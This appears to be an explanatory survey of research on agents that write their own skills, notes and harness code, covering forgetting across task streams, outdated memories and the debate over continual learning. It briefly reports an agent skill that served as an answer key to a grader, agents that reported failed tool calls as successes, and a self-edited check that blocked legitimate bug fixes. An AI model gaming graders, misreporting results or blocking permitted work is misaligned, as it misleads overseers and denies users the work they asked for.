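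On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks on simulated health records, GRASP raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8%. The best of five rival methods reached 67.8%. Moll and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version | Accuracy on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8% |
| No limit on regressions | 81.8% |
| Can add skills but not change or remove them | 80.2% |
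| Runs the tests but ignores the results | 67.2% or 70.8%, depending on how it chooses |
| Applies four untested edits per round | 63.5% |
| No skills | 40.6% |
| Applies one untested edit per round | 40.1% |

With one untested edit per round, an agent with written skills did no better than one without any. Four untested edits per round helped, perhaps because they covered more kinds of failure, but the agent still scored 25 points below the full method. The versions that ran every test but ignored the results used as much computation for testing as the full method, so the extra computation can't explain the improvement.

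An acceptance test alone may not be enough for new types of task. When Moll and colleagues added the test to the five rival methods, with one proposal at a time, all five improved on familiar types of task but none improved on new ones. GRASP raised accuracy on new types from 8.7% to 56.3%. Moll and colleagues attribute this gain to its small library, which averaged five skills and allowed changes and deletions.

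The method needs training tasks with known outcomes and more than eight test runs for each one. The removal experiments also used only one model and one benchmark. On a harder version of MedAgentBench, GRASP had the best score on familiar task types with three of five models.

### Self-written and human-written skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and agent-written skills on 87 professional tasks. Three agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) scored 18.2 to 24.8 points higher with human-written skills than with no skills, but 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves. In an earlier version of the results, which *SoK* (2026) cites, the average loss from self-written skills was 1.3 points.

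Li and colleagues read some of the records to find out why. Often the agent never opened the skills. In other cases a skill contained an error stated as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimeters, and the agent followed it and calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The clearest success came from a skill that worked as an answer key, because it named the exact components the grader would check.

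But these agents wrote their skills before attempting the tasks, under instructions not to solve them. The experiment tested whether a model can write down a procedure it has never tried, rather than whether it can draw lessons from past runs. Results improve when the agent can learn from its attempts. On 83 tasks from the same benchmark, Tao and colleagues found that agents using untested skills they had written themselves scored 42.9%, slightly worse than agents with no skills. Agents using skills revised and tested with Skill∞ did better than those using human-written skills.

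Other studies fall between these results. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), agents did better on two benchmarks with skills they wrote themselves than with none, but worse than with human-written skills. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of investment tasks (excluding one model), but accuracy rarely improved. So getting agents to load their skills isn't enough if nobody has tested what the skills contain.

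The human-written skills in both comparisons had the advantage of being checked beforehand, so the results partly measure the value of checking a skill, regardless of who wrote it. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their figures probably overstate how much skills help with ordinary work. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) revised its human-written skills so that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find and use them, and removed those that agents seldom opened.

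### When written lessons help

Written lessons help most when similar tasks recur, the agent can find out whether it succeeded, and the lessons are tested. GRASP's results outside medicine show how much recurrence matters. With gpt-oss-120b, it added 28.4 points on ALFWorld and 20.6 on an online shopping benchmark, where tasks repeat in form and software can check the result. It added 5.0 points on database tasks and only 0.9 on open-ended operating system tasks, a gain that could be due to chance.

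In the epidemiology sequence of Continual Learning Bench, agents receive no score between rounds, so they can't tell whether their estimates were any good. The best system, GPT-5.4 with its whole history, earned 0.96 out of a possible 3.24, and it did slightly better with its memory wiped. The missing feedback may not be the only reason, because the studies also contain misleading correlations. In one run, an agent decided that relevant evidence from earlier studies didn't apply, and gave 28 different groups of patients the same three survival estimates.

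## Do the lessons survive when the tasks change?

An agent's work rarely stays the same. The refund shop may start selling concert tickets, or a programming agent that has been fixing bugs may spend a month writing tests. Chen and colleagues, from the research institute Mila and Google DeepMind, tested how self-improving agents cope with such changes. They compared GEPA, which in this study rewrites one section of the prompt; ReasoningBank, which loads lessons from the most similar past task; and Meta-Harness, which can edit the prompt, memory, skills and control code. All the agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash and were told only whether each task had succeeded.

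### Four streams of tasks

The tasks came from three benchmarks. In BIRD, the agent answers questions by querying a database. In BFCL, it carries out users' requests by calling functions, such as those of a travel-booking service. In ScienceWorld, it performs experiments in a text-based simulation. Chen and colleagues arranged the tasks into four streams of blocks, and each block has 50 training tasks of one kind.

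| Stream | Blocks, in order | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Formula 1 database, coding-community database, medical database | The subject and the layout of the tables |
| Workflow | Incomplete requests, complete requests | Whether the agent should ask the user questions |
| Domain | Science experiments, complete requests, Formula 1 database | The whole environment |
| Compound | Coding-community database, Formula 1 database, incomplete requests, complete requests | Topic, then domain, then workflow |

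Chen and colleagues did not tell the agent when a block ended or that it should protect what it had learned. After each block, they froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks from every group in the stream, including groups that had not yet appeared.

### Measuring what an agent learns and loses

Let A(t, k) be the accuracy on task group k after t training tasks, and let B(k) be the accuracy of the starting harness. The block for group k begins after task s and ends with task e, and the stream ends with task T. Chen and colleagues define four quantities:

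- plasticity: P(k) = A(e, k) − B(k)
- interference before the agent trains on the group: I(k) = average of max(0, B(k) − A(t, k)) over the tests with 0 < t ≤ s
- forgetting afterward: F(k) = max(0, A(e, k) − A(T, k))
- stability: S(k) = −(I(k) + F(k))

The figures for a whole stream are averages over its groups. Stability is 0 if the agent loses nothing and negative otherwise. It can't be positive, because the formulas don't count improvements outside a group's own block. With GEPA, for example, accuracy on the science experiments was 4.7 points above its starting level after their own block and 7.5 points above it at the end of the stream, but stability for that group was 0.

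The formulas count a score that drops by chance as a loss. Most test sets had 50 tasks with eight attempts at each, so scores had a standard error of up to 2.5 points across reruns of the same tests. A loss of one or two points is therefore weak evidence of a real decline by itself.

### When asking questions stops paying

GEPA's largest loss came in the workflow stream. In the first block, users leave out details the agent needs, so it has to ask for them. In the second, users supply everything, and the scoring penalizes needless questions.

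| GEPA's accuracy | Incomplete requests | Complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 53.8% | 77.3% |
| After training on incomplete requests | 69.3% | about 79% |
| After training on complete requests | 56.3% | 83.8% |

Plasticity averages 11.0 points, with 15.5 for the first group and 6.5 for the second. The agent then lost 13.0 points to forgetting on incomplete requests, and there was no interference with complete ones, so stability is −(13.0 + 0)/2 = −6.5. Averaged over both groups, the agent still finished 4.5 points above its starting accuracy.

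The agent's behavior changed along with its scores. At first it rarely asked for missing details. After the first block, it did so in 29.8% of its attempts at incomplete requests, but after the second, in only 11.2%.

These two groups don't really conflict, because one rule covers both: ask if a required detail is missing, and otherwise go ahead. This is like the exception for faulty toasters in the refund example. On the compound stream, which ends with the same two blocks, GEPA finished 12.0 points up on incomplete requests and 5.0 up on complete ones. So a single prompt can hold both lessons, but GEPA doesn't reliably find one that does. No task in the first block penalizes asking too often, and none in the second penalizes never asking.

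Meta-Harness showed the opposite pattern, keeping its gain on incomplete requests in the workflow stream but losing 10.2 points in the compound stream. In the compound stream, it had added a rule against guessing missing details to its prompt, memory and skill files, but a later edit replaced the rule in all three with instructions to act at once. The agent then asked for details in 8.5% of attempts, down from 60.8%.

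### Gains and losses over all four streams

Most of the agents still ended up better than they started. The table gives the change in accuracy at the end of each stream, in percentage points, followed by the averages over the four streams.

| | GEPA | ReasoningBank | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | −1.7 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Domain | +6.2 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Compound | +5.8 | +2.8 | +0.8 |
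| Average change | +3.7 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Average plasticity | 6.2 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Average stability | −4.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. GEPA fits this pattern, as it learned the most and forgot the most. But the pattern comes partly from how stability and plasticity are defined. An agent that learns nothing in a block has little to forget, and a lucky score at the end of a block raises both plasticity and apparent forgetting. The trade-off also isn't strict, since ReasoningBank did slightly better than Meta-Harness on both measures.

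Meta-Harness looks stable in the topic and workflow streams mainly because it changed little. Its acceptance test, which used only the current kind of task, rejected at least half of the proposed edits. When Chen and colleagues removed the test, stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in the topic stream and from −0.5 to −5.5 in the workflow stream.

### How a shared prompt loses lessons

The agent reads the same prompt before every task, so a rule written for one kind of task affects all the others. After the two database blocks in the compound stream, GEPA's prompt contained instructions to explore the available data and test every command before answering. On incomplete requests, these instructions pushed the agent toward looking things up instead of asking the user. Before it had trained on any such requests, its accuracy on them fell 6.8 points below the starting level with GEPA and 4.8 points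 below with Meta-Harness.

Later rewrites also displace earlier rules. In the topic stream, rules from the Formula 1 block made up all of GEPA's added text at first, 75% after the second block and 40% after the third. Over the same period, the gain on Formula 1 questions fell from 7.5 points to 3.5 and then to −2.0.

But shortening a rule doesn't always destroy its benefit. In the compound stream, GEPA condensed seven sections about databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034. By the end, the agent had lost all of its 4.0-point gain on the Formula 1 database but kept 6.0 points of its 7.0-point gain on the coding-community database.

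In the domain stream, GEPA added new sections to its text and kept all six sections about science experiments word for word. The text grew from 4,372 to 7,621 characters, and the agent forgot nothing. The method doesn't guarantee this, since the same optimizer condensed its text in the compound stream. ACE's playbook of separate items would protect old rules from being condensed, but those rules could still interfere with other tasks if the agent read all of them every time.

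### Requests that look alike

ReasoningBank's retrieval avoids some of this interference. It measures the similarity of two requests by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. In the domain stream, the closest past request of the same kind had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.95, compared with 0.57 to 0.63 for other kinds. Once the store contained lessons from a group, the agent never loaded another group's lessons for that group's requests, and it forgot nothing.

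However, the store has no lessons for a group before that group's block begins, and the software loads the closest match anyway. In the compound stream, the agent therefore received advice about databases while handling incomplete requests, and its accuracy fell by up to 3.2 points. Requiring a minimum similarity before loading a lesson might prevent some of these bad matches.

No minimum similarity score can separate incomplete requests from complete ones, because their wording is nearly identical. A request's closest match has an average similarity of about 0.84, whether the match is from the same group or the other one. By the end of the workflow stream, the agent loaded a lesson from complete requests in 52% of its attempts at incomplete ones. Its gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5.

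The refund shop could have the same problem. "I'd like my money back for order 1182" might refer to a kettle or a concert ticket. The order record would show which, but the software chooses a lesson before the agent opens that record.

### A coding agent that blocks its own fixes

Agents can forget far more when they write their rules into code. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a small coding agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, on one kind of programming work and then on another. They used 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks from SWT-Bench that involve writing tests to expose a bug, and 30 tasks from FeatureBench that involve adding new features. One set of experiments used Meta-Harness to edit the harness, and the other used AHE, a method in which one agent diagnoses failures and another edits the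 code.

The starting harness solved 82% of the bug-fixing tasks. AHE raised this to 96% and Meta-Harness to 94%. After five more rounds on new features, the Meta-Harness agent solved only 32% of the bug-fixing tasks, and the AHE agent had lost 29% of its earlier score. After five rounds on writing tests, the AHE agent solved none of the bug-fixing tasks and the Meta-Harness agent almost none. Both agents ended up worse at fixing bugs than they were with the starting harness.

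To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues compared versions of the code and read the records of failed runs. They then added typical edits, one type at a time, to the best bug-fixing harness:

| Edit added | Bug-fixing tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 246 seconds |
| Submission check learned from writing tests | 0% | 416 seconds |
| Workflow learned from adding features | 66% | 822 seconds |
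| Rules about time and retries learned from adding features | 96% | 440 seconds |

The submission check rejected any answer that changed files other than tests. That makes sense when the task is to write a test, but it blocks every bug fix. Checks and reminders of this kind accounted for 87.1% of the cases where the agent failed a task it had previously solved. The workflow edit also blocked commands for downloading packages and code, which some bug fixes need.

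The model could still fix bugs, but the harness's submission check stopped it from submitting the fix, and deleting a few lines would probably restore most of the score. Repairing GEPA's prompt would require someone to recover the old wording. The losses here may have been so much larger than those Chen and colleagues found because a model can ignore a misleading instruction but can't get past a check, enforced in code, that rejects its work.

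The experiment covers one model and few tasks, and selection probably inflated the best scores a little, but neither problem could explain a fall from 96% to zero.

### Facts that go out of date

Lessons can also fail when the kind of task stays the same but the facts change. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that has to choose the right tool for each job and saves its experience. Partway through a stream of 160 tasks, a different tool becomes the right one, without any announcement. They measured how often the agent succeeded during this reversal, over 50 repetitions:

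| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| Keeps every note active | 21.0% |
| Replaces a note after a new success | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clears the memory after failures | 79.6% |
| Revokes notes that new evidence contradicts | 95.0% |

An agent that kept every note did worse than one with no memory. Replacing notes after new successes didn't help, because an agent that keeps following an outdated note doesn't get the success it needs to replace that note.

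Let r be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated note, u the chance that it then follows the note, and b the benefit it gets from notes that are still correct. In a simplified model, memory does more harm than good when

r × u > b

TEPA, the method in the last row, gives each note a key and a value. The key might be "refund limit for kettles" and the value "30 days". The software counts how often later evidence supports the note (s) and how often it contradicts it (f), and estimates its reliability as

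q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It revokes the note if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone can be slow, because a note with 10 supporting observations would need 25 contradictions. A second rule therefore uses only recent results, and revokes the note if there are at least three and fewer than 34% were successes. Revoked notes go into an archive, and the agent no longer retrieves them during ordinary work.

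The 95.0% shows that the rule works under ideal conditions, with a fixed program making the choices and keys that the researchers defined in advance. It does not measure how well a language model would do with the rule. In a similar simulation with changing user preferences, keeping every note cut success to 13.8%, from 83.7% with no memory. An extended version of TEPA reached 87.2% during the reversal, but it did no better than no memory over the whole stream.

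Zhou and colleagues also used a real model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to answer questions about facts that change. Revoking old facts raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.0%, but so did simply replacing each fact with its latest version. TEPA's accuracy was only 4% on questions that required combining several facts.

Language models can rely on an outdated fact even when the prompt also contains the correction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. With the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one of the unrelated statements with an outdated version of the fact reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every mistake repeated the outdated version.

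However, the outdated versions often matched common knowledge, and the new ones contradicted it. For example, the test counted Thomas Kyd as the correct author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author, as the outdated answer. The models may have relied on what they learned in training. A change in the shop's refund limit would be a fairer test.

### Possible remedies

An agent could keep a separate store of lessons for each kind of task, so that it never applies rules about kettles to ticket requests. None of these studies tested this directly. ReasoningBank's results in the domain stream are encouraging, but the requests in that stream were easy to tell apart.

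The hard part is telling the types of task apart. In an early version of the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Meta-Harness wrote code that required test files for test-writing tasks and source code for the rest. But the code recognized test-writing tasks by a phrase that appeared in all of them. After the researchers reworded the tasks, Meta-Harness no longer wrote code that treated the two types differently.

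*Skill-V* (2026) gives each skill a contract that states when the skill applies, and revises the contract when the skill fails. The system succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 85.9% of tasks on a shopping benchmark, but these figures don't measure how much the agent forgets when it moves from one benchmark to another. Keeping lessons in separate stores may also confine a general lesson, such as checking the date before paying a refund, to one store when it would help in several.

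**Retiring old notes.** Age is a poor guide to which notes to retire, since old notes may still be right and recent ones may already be wrong. In TEPA's simulation, favoring recent notes worked about as badly as keeping every note active. Whether a note has been contradicted is a better guide, but the software also has to find any conclusions the agent drew from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), correcting a fact but leaving such a conclusion in memory gave 90.7% accuracy, and removing the conclusion raised it to 99.6%.

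Deleting or overwriting the old note causes a different problem, because the agent may later need it to answer questions about what used to be true. *PACMI* (2026) tested a memory that a model rewrote in place, and only 42% of answers to questions about the past were correct. An archive preserves old facts while keeping them out of everyday use.

Some changes produce nothing that contradicts an agent's notes. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that most memory systems update only when new information arrives, so a note can go out of date unnoticed if someone changes a database without telling the agent. Successful experience can make this worse. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking its results. After the tool changed without notice, they reported failures as successes, and when the documentation was incomplete they did worse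 than agents with no experience. An agent could recheck its notes from time to time, but that uses computation even when nothing has changed.

**Replaying earlier tasks.** An acceptance test can replay old tasks, as GRASP's does. Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessEvolve*, accept an edit only if

new score − old score ≥ δ on the current batch, and

old score − new score ≤ ε on each of the last R batches

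Jiang and colleagues use batches of 40 tasks, with δ = 0, ε = 0.025 and R = 2. An edit can therefore reduce the number of solved tasks by at most one in each of the last two batches. But if the refund shop received 120 ticket requests in a row, both of those batches would contain only tickets, and the test would no longer protect the kettle rules. A better test would keep some examples of every kind of task. Jiang and colleagues drew their batches from shuffled tasks and never ran the system without this test, so their results don't show how much forgetting it prevents.

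Mixing old and new tasks during training isn't enough by itself. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the four groups of the compound stream together, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the groups still had to share the limited space in one prompt. ReasoningBank's gain fell from 2.8 to 2.3, and only Meta-Harness improved, from 0.8 to 1.9.

Rerunning old tasks before accepting a change takes little compute and would still catch the worst failures. Rerunning five old bug fixes, for example, would almost certainly have exposed the submission check that blocked them all. But this test can't catch failures on kinds of task the agent has never seen, because there are no old examples to rerun.

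## Why is rewriting notes not the same as online learning?

An agent that edits its notes after every task fits the loose definition of online learning, since it updates after each experience. It can also fit the formal definition, in which a learner works through rounds t = 1 to T. In each round it picks an option x(t) from a set X and then incurs a loss, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option, chosen with hindsight:

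R(T) = Σ loss(t, x(t)) − min over x in X of Σ loss(t, x)

Both sums run over all T rounds. The learner succeeds if its average regret, R(T)/T, shrinks toward zero.

Suppose the refund agent revises its rules as it works. Over the first 100 requests it makes 18 mistakes, and the best single set of rules would have made 6. Its regret is the difference, 12, or 0.12 per request. After 1,000 requests it has made 75 mistakes, against 60 for the best rules. Its regret is now 15, but that is only 0.015 per request, so the agent has done almost as well as the best rules would have.

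A standard method for choosing from a fixed list of N options gives each option a weight, lowers the weights of options that do badly, and picks at random in proportion to the weights. With losses between 0 and 1 and the right settings, its expected regret over T rounds is guaranteed to be at most √((T/2) × ln N). For four candidate prompts and 1,000 requests, that is about 26 more mistakes than the best single prompt would make. But the guarantee requires knowing after each round how every option would have done. An agent usually sees only the result of the notes it used, and it keeps writing new ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

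Nothing in the definition mentions weights. The dispute is really about which options X contains. An agent that only writes notes chooses among harnesses c around one fixed set of weights θ₀, while an agent that also trains itself can change both:

min over θ and c of loss(θ, c) ≤ min over c of loss(θ₀, c)

A note-writing agent can therefore have almost no regret and still do badly, if no text makes its model good at the work. Some objections to notes are that the best text is hard to find and use. Others are that even the best text falls far short of what training could achieve.

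### The saxophone argument

Many skills are hard to put into words. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that notes cannot teach them. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student has to leave at the first mistake, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argues that no student would succeed, however good the instructions became. An agent with fixed weights is always in the same position as that next student.

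Patel had spent over 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, the model's suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. They improved once it had Patel's rewrites to work from, but it lost what it had learned about Patel's style when the session ended.

The essay example is weaker than the saxophone analogy because the model learned the style from text in its context, and an agent could save the rewritten paragraphs and load them next time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, calls the lost style a "Skill Issue" in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and argues that far more work could go into tools that do this. The saxophone analogy also has limits, since a language model is often more like a trained musician reading advice about an unfamiliar piece than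 a beginner. The analogy works best for skills the model lacks and for work whose lessons are hard to record as text. Patel accepts that software engineering suffers less because so much of it is already text.

### What else notes cost

For a written lesson to help, the agent has to guess what will matter later, and the software has to guess which notes suit the new task. In Patel's example of the first guess failing, Claude Code undid a hard-won optimization because its summary of a long session left out the reason for the change. A wrong second guess led ReasoningBank to confuse complete and incomplete requests.

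Context also takes a lot of memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in what is known as the KV cache, for reuse. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) puts this at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model. A million tokens would then need about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes needed for the model's weights. Training, by contrast, fitted 15 trillion tokens into those weights, at about 0.075 bits per token. That is a 35-million-fold difference in storage per token, although it doesn't mean that the context holds 35 million times as much useful knowledge. Newer designs shrink the cache, and notes on disk take up none of it until the agent opens them. But an hour of video comes to roughly a million tokens, so a video editor's agent could not simply keep six months of work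 in context.

The agent also has to reread its notes for every task. Similar rereading made the long chat in Bajaj's test more expensive, even though it needed fewer queries. A trained model doesn't have to reread what it learned, though training it costs money.

The most serious objection is that notes add no ability to the model. They can supply a missing fact or point the model to a method it can already carry out, but they don't make it better at understanding what it reads.

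### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model trained by imitation cannot reproduce continual learning while its weights stay fixed. For example, a program learning the video game Breakout starts with random moves, and an update rule changes its weights over a million steps until it plays well. A second network is trained on the whole process to predict the program's next move. Engineers then freeze the second network's weights.

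The frozen network may imitate the player well at any one level of skill. To imitate the learning as well, it would have to work out, using only its context and temporary calculations, how a million weight updates would change another network. In practice, the only way to find that out is to perform the updates, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it. By the same reasoning, a language model can imitate someone who knows a subject, but not the years in which people build a new science that nobody has yet described. Byrnes uses "real" continual learning only for growth of that kind, where new ideas build on earlier ones, and doesn't count storing new facts.

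The argument is strong for a model working alone over a very long time, but weaker for an agent with tools. Such an agent can write, test and save a program that later lets it do things the model couldn't do by reasoning in text. It could even write and run code that trains a network, though that would mean changing some weights, which Byrnes argues is necessary. The argument also doesn't establish how much a frozen model can learn before it falls behind. Learning a shop's refund procedures may require far less learning than founding a science.

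Modern models learn from reward as well as by imitation. A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten extends the argument to reward training, and quotes Byrnes as believing that no modification of post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) could produce real continual learning. The Breakout example doesn't prove that belief, and reward could at least train a model to make better use of its context.

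### The case for better notes and new models

Notes might be good enough even if they can't do everything that training can. On the view sometimes called prosaic continual learning, the agent's files hold what is particular to one workplace, while greater general ability comes from each new model, which is given the same files. Suppose an agent has a context window of a million tokens, keeps half of it free for the task, and adds 2,000 tokens of notes a day that must stay in context. It would run out of space for notes after 250 days. By then a newer model could probably condense them, and longer documents can stay on disk in the meantime. Developers can also train models to write better notes by scoring how well a fresh copy of the model works with them.

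Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel in 2025 that continual learning, as Patel presents it, is a systems problem rather than a learning problem. Lambert expected better context management in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Lambert's prediction that scaling up existing systems will give results "indistinguishable from how humans do it". It also quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks models could transform society even if they never gained continual learning. Mowshowitz's claim is about how much the missing ability matters, so Patel could still be right about notes if it is true.

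Releasing a new model every few months helps less with skills that only one employer needs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel replied that another lab prepares its slides differently, and a person learns each new version of the task without anyone building a training program for it. A general release is unlikely to cover every lab's practices. A lab could give its agent labeled examples, but whether that works depends on how well the model can already distinguish macrophages from other dots.

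Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubts that the gap is a difference in kind. In a reply to Patel's first essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Current models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He also thinks that simple additional training would probably have solved Patel's podcast tasks, and that poor learning on the job isn't what holds models back in most useful work.

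Notes have an advantage when a lesson turns out to be harmful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that people can delete a bad document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

### Where the disagreement stands

Patel argues that even if six months of work could one day fit into a context, that would not be a full answer. In the June 2026 essay, Patel says people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, which helps them generalize. Developers can't simply switch to training, Patel adds, because changing a model's weights usefully takes far more data than one user provides. Learning in context takes very few examples, but it needs a great deal of memory, while weights are compact. The code editor Cursor does update a model from use, but it gets over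 400 million requests a day, and they all train the model on the same task, predicting which edits people accept.

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December, Patel expected developers to release partial versions of this ability in 2026 but thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. The June 2026 essay describes how this might work at the end of 2027: an agent works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down, and the developer trains the lessons of successful weeks into the model. In August 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeated the saxophone argument, this time with the students writing the notes themselves. Patel still maintains that no sequence of notes would let a new student play well on the first try.

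Others expected faster progress. One of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027* replied to the first essay and gave even odds of it happening by the end of 2028, reasoning that automated AI research should speed up the discovery of new methods. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel still treats continual learning as unsolved in the August essay.

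In June 2026, Byrnes still expected language models to remain bad at some important things, but acknowledged that they might keep improving at others, just as chess programs get stronger every year without learning to do anything else.

### Puzzles that come back

These arguments rest mostly on analogies and personal experience. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, November 2026) tested note-writing agents and a trained model on the same ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one colored grid into another, and the solver has to infer the rule from examples. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so an agent can't do well just by recalling facts from training.

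The main stream has 200 puzzles, eight for each of 25 rules. Four rules are active at a time, each for a short spell, and the agent returns to them later. The median gap between visits to a rule is 5 puzzles and the longest is 141. Each visit brings a new grid, so the agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. The agent sees the same label whenever a rule returns, and is told in its instructions that rules recur.

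The agent has a feedback budget of 16 points, which covers up to eight wrong answers and eight demonstrations (extra solved examples of the rule). Each uses one point, and a wrong answer tells the agent only that it was wrong. If the agent never solves the puzzle, it is counted as having used all 16 points, so giving up never uses less of the budget than asking for help. An agent that requests three demonstrations, gives one wrong answer and then succeeds has used 4/16, or 25%, of its budget.

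After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and give it two tests of 100 puzzles. One uses fresh puzzles for the 25 familiar rules. The other uses 100 unfamiliar puzzles from ARC's evaluation set. They compare the agent with its reset baseline:

S = (reset spend − learner spend) / reset spend

S is the share of the reset agent's budget use that the learner saves. If the reset agent uses 50% of its budget and the learner uses 35.5%, then S = (50 − 35.5)/50 = 0.29. A learner that uses 60.4% when its reset agent uses 84.7% also gets 0.29, though it is much worse at the puzzles. S measures how much the agent gained from its experience, but it is a poor guide to how good the agent is.

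For the stream itself, Lenton and colleagues use a second measure, the share learned:

L = (reset spend − learner spend) / (reset spend − perfect-memory spend)

An agent with perfect memory uses as much as the reset agent on its first visit to each rule and nothing on later visits. If the reset agent used 50% on every puzzle, the agent with perfect memory would average 50 × 25/200 = 6.25%. A learner that averaged 30% would have L = (50 − 30)/(50 − 6.25), or about 0.46.

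### What notes saved

Most of the experiments used two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, both running in an open-source harness called prime-agent. Two simpler systems served as comparisons. One only keeps the demonstrations it has bought and shows them again for free. The other, the program library, prompts the model to write a program that reproduces the demonstrations, saves it under the rule's label and runs it first when the rule comes up again. The table gives the share saved on each test.

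| What the agent keeps | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new puzzles | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Its own notes and programs, with expert guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GLM's notes and programs, with expert guidance | 0.34 | −0.05 | – | – |
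| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

Without expert guidance, neither model's harness did as well as simply keeping the demonstrations. The guidance told the agent to do what the program library does: write a program for each rule, test it on the demonstrations, store it and look for it next time. That raised GLM's saving on familiar rules to 0.74. The harness had already been able to learn, but the agent hadn't identified what was worth keeping. Guidance alone didn't help Qwen, which also needed GLM to write the programs.

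Retrieval was a large part of the problem. GLM wrote 106 notes that covered all 25 rules in words. But prime-agent showed it only six notes at the start of each session, chosen before the next puzzle was revealed. GLM encountered a rule it already had notes on 154 times, but was shown the right note in only 40 of those cases. In those 40, it solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of its budget. In the other 114, it used 23.7%, almost as much as the 24.7% that the reset agent used on returning rules.

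Other harnesses lost their lessons in different ways. With the commercial model GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent kept nothing between sessions because notes last only if the agent marks them as global, which it never did in 600 sessions. Hermes Agent loaded its skills on nearly every return, but they mostly held general advice that didn't reduce spending. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, never promoted a note to the file it reads at the start of each session. With expert guidance and the model's high reasoning setting, all three saved between 0.62 and 0.72 on familiar rules.

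Notes and programs barely helped on new puzzles. The one clear exception was GLM using its own notes, which saved 0.08 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.12) across three runs and many repeated tests combined. The 0.07 saved with expert guidance has an interval that includes zero. So notes can help slightly with unfamiliar work, but the effect is so small that it did not show up in a single run.

### Better retrieval doesn't close the gap

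Poor retrieval can't explain the results on new puzzles. Lenton and colleagues put all 71 files that GLM had stored, about 89,000 tokens, into every request to Qwen's main agent. Qwen then saved 0.64 on familiar rules, about as much as with trained weights, but only 0.02 on new puzzles, which is indistinguishable from zero. In another test, GLM wrote Qwen a letter with whatever advice would help most on future puzzles, including unseen ones, but the letter didn't help on new puzzles either.

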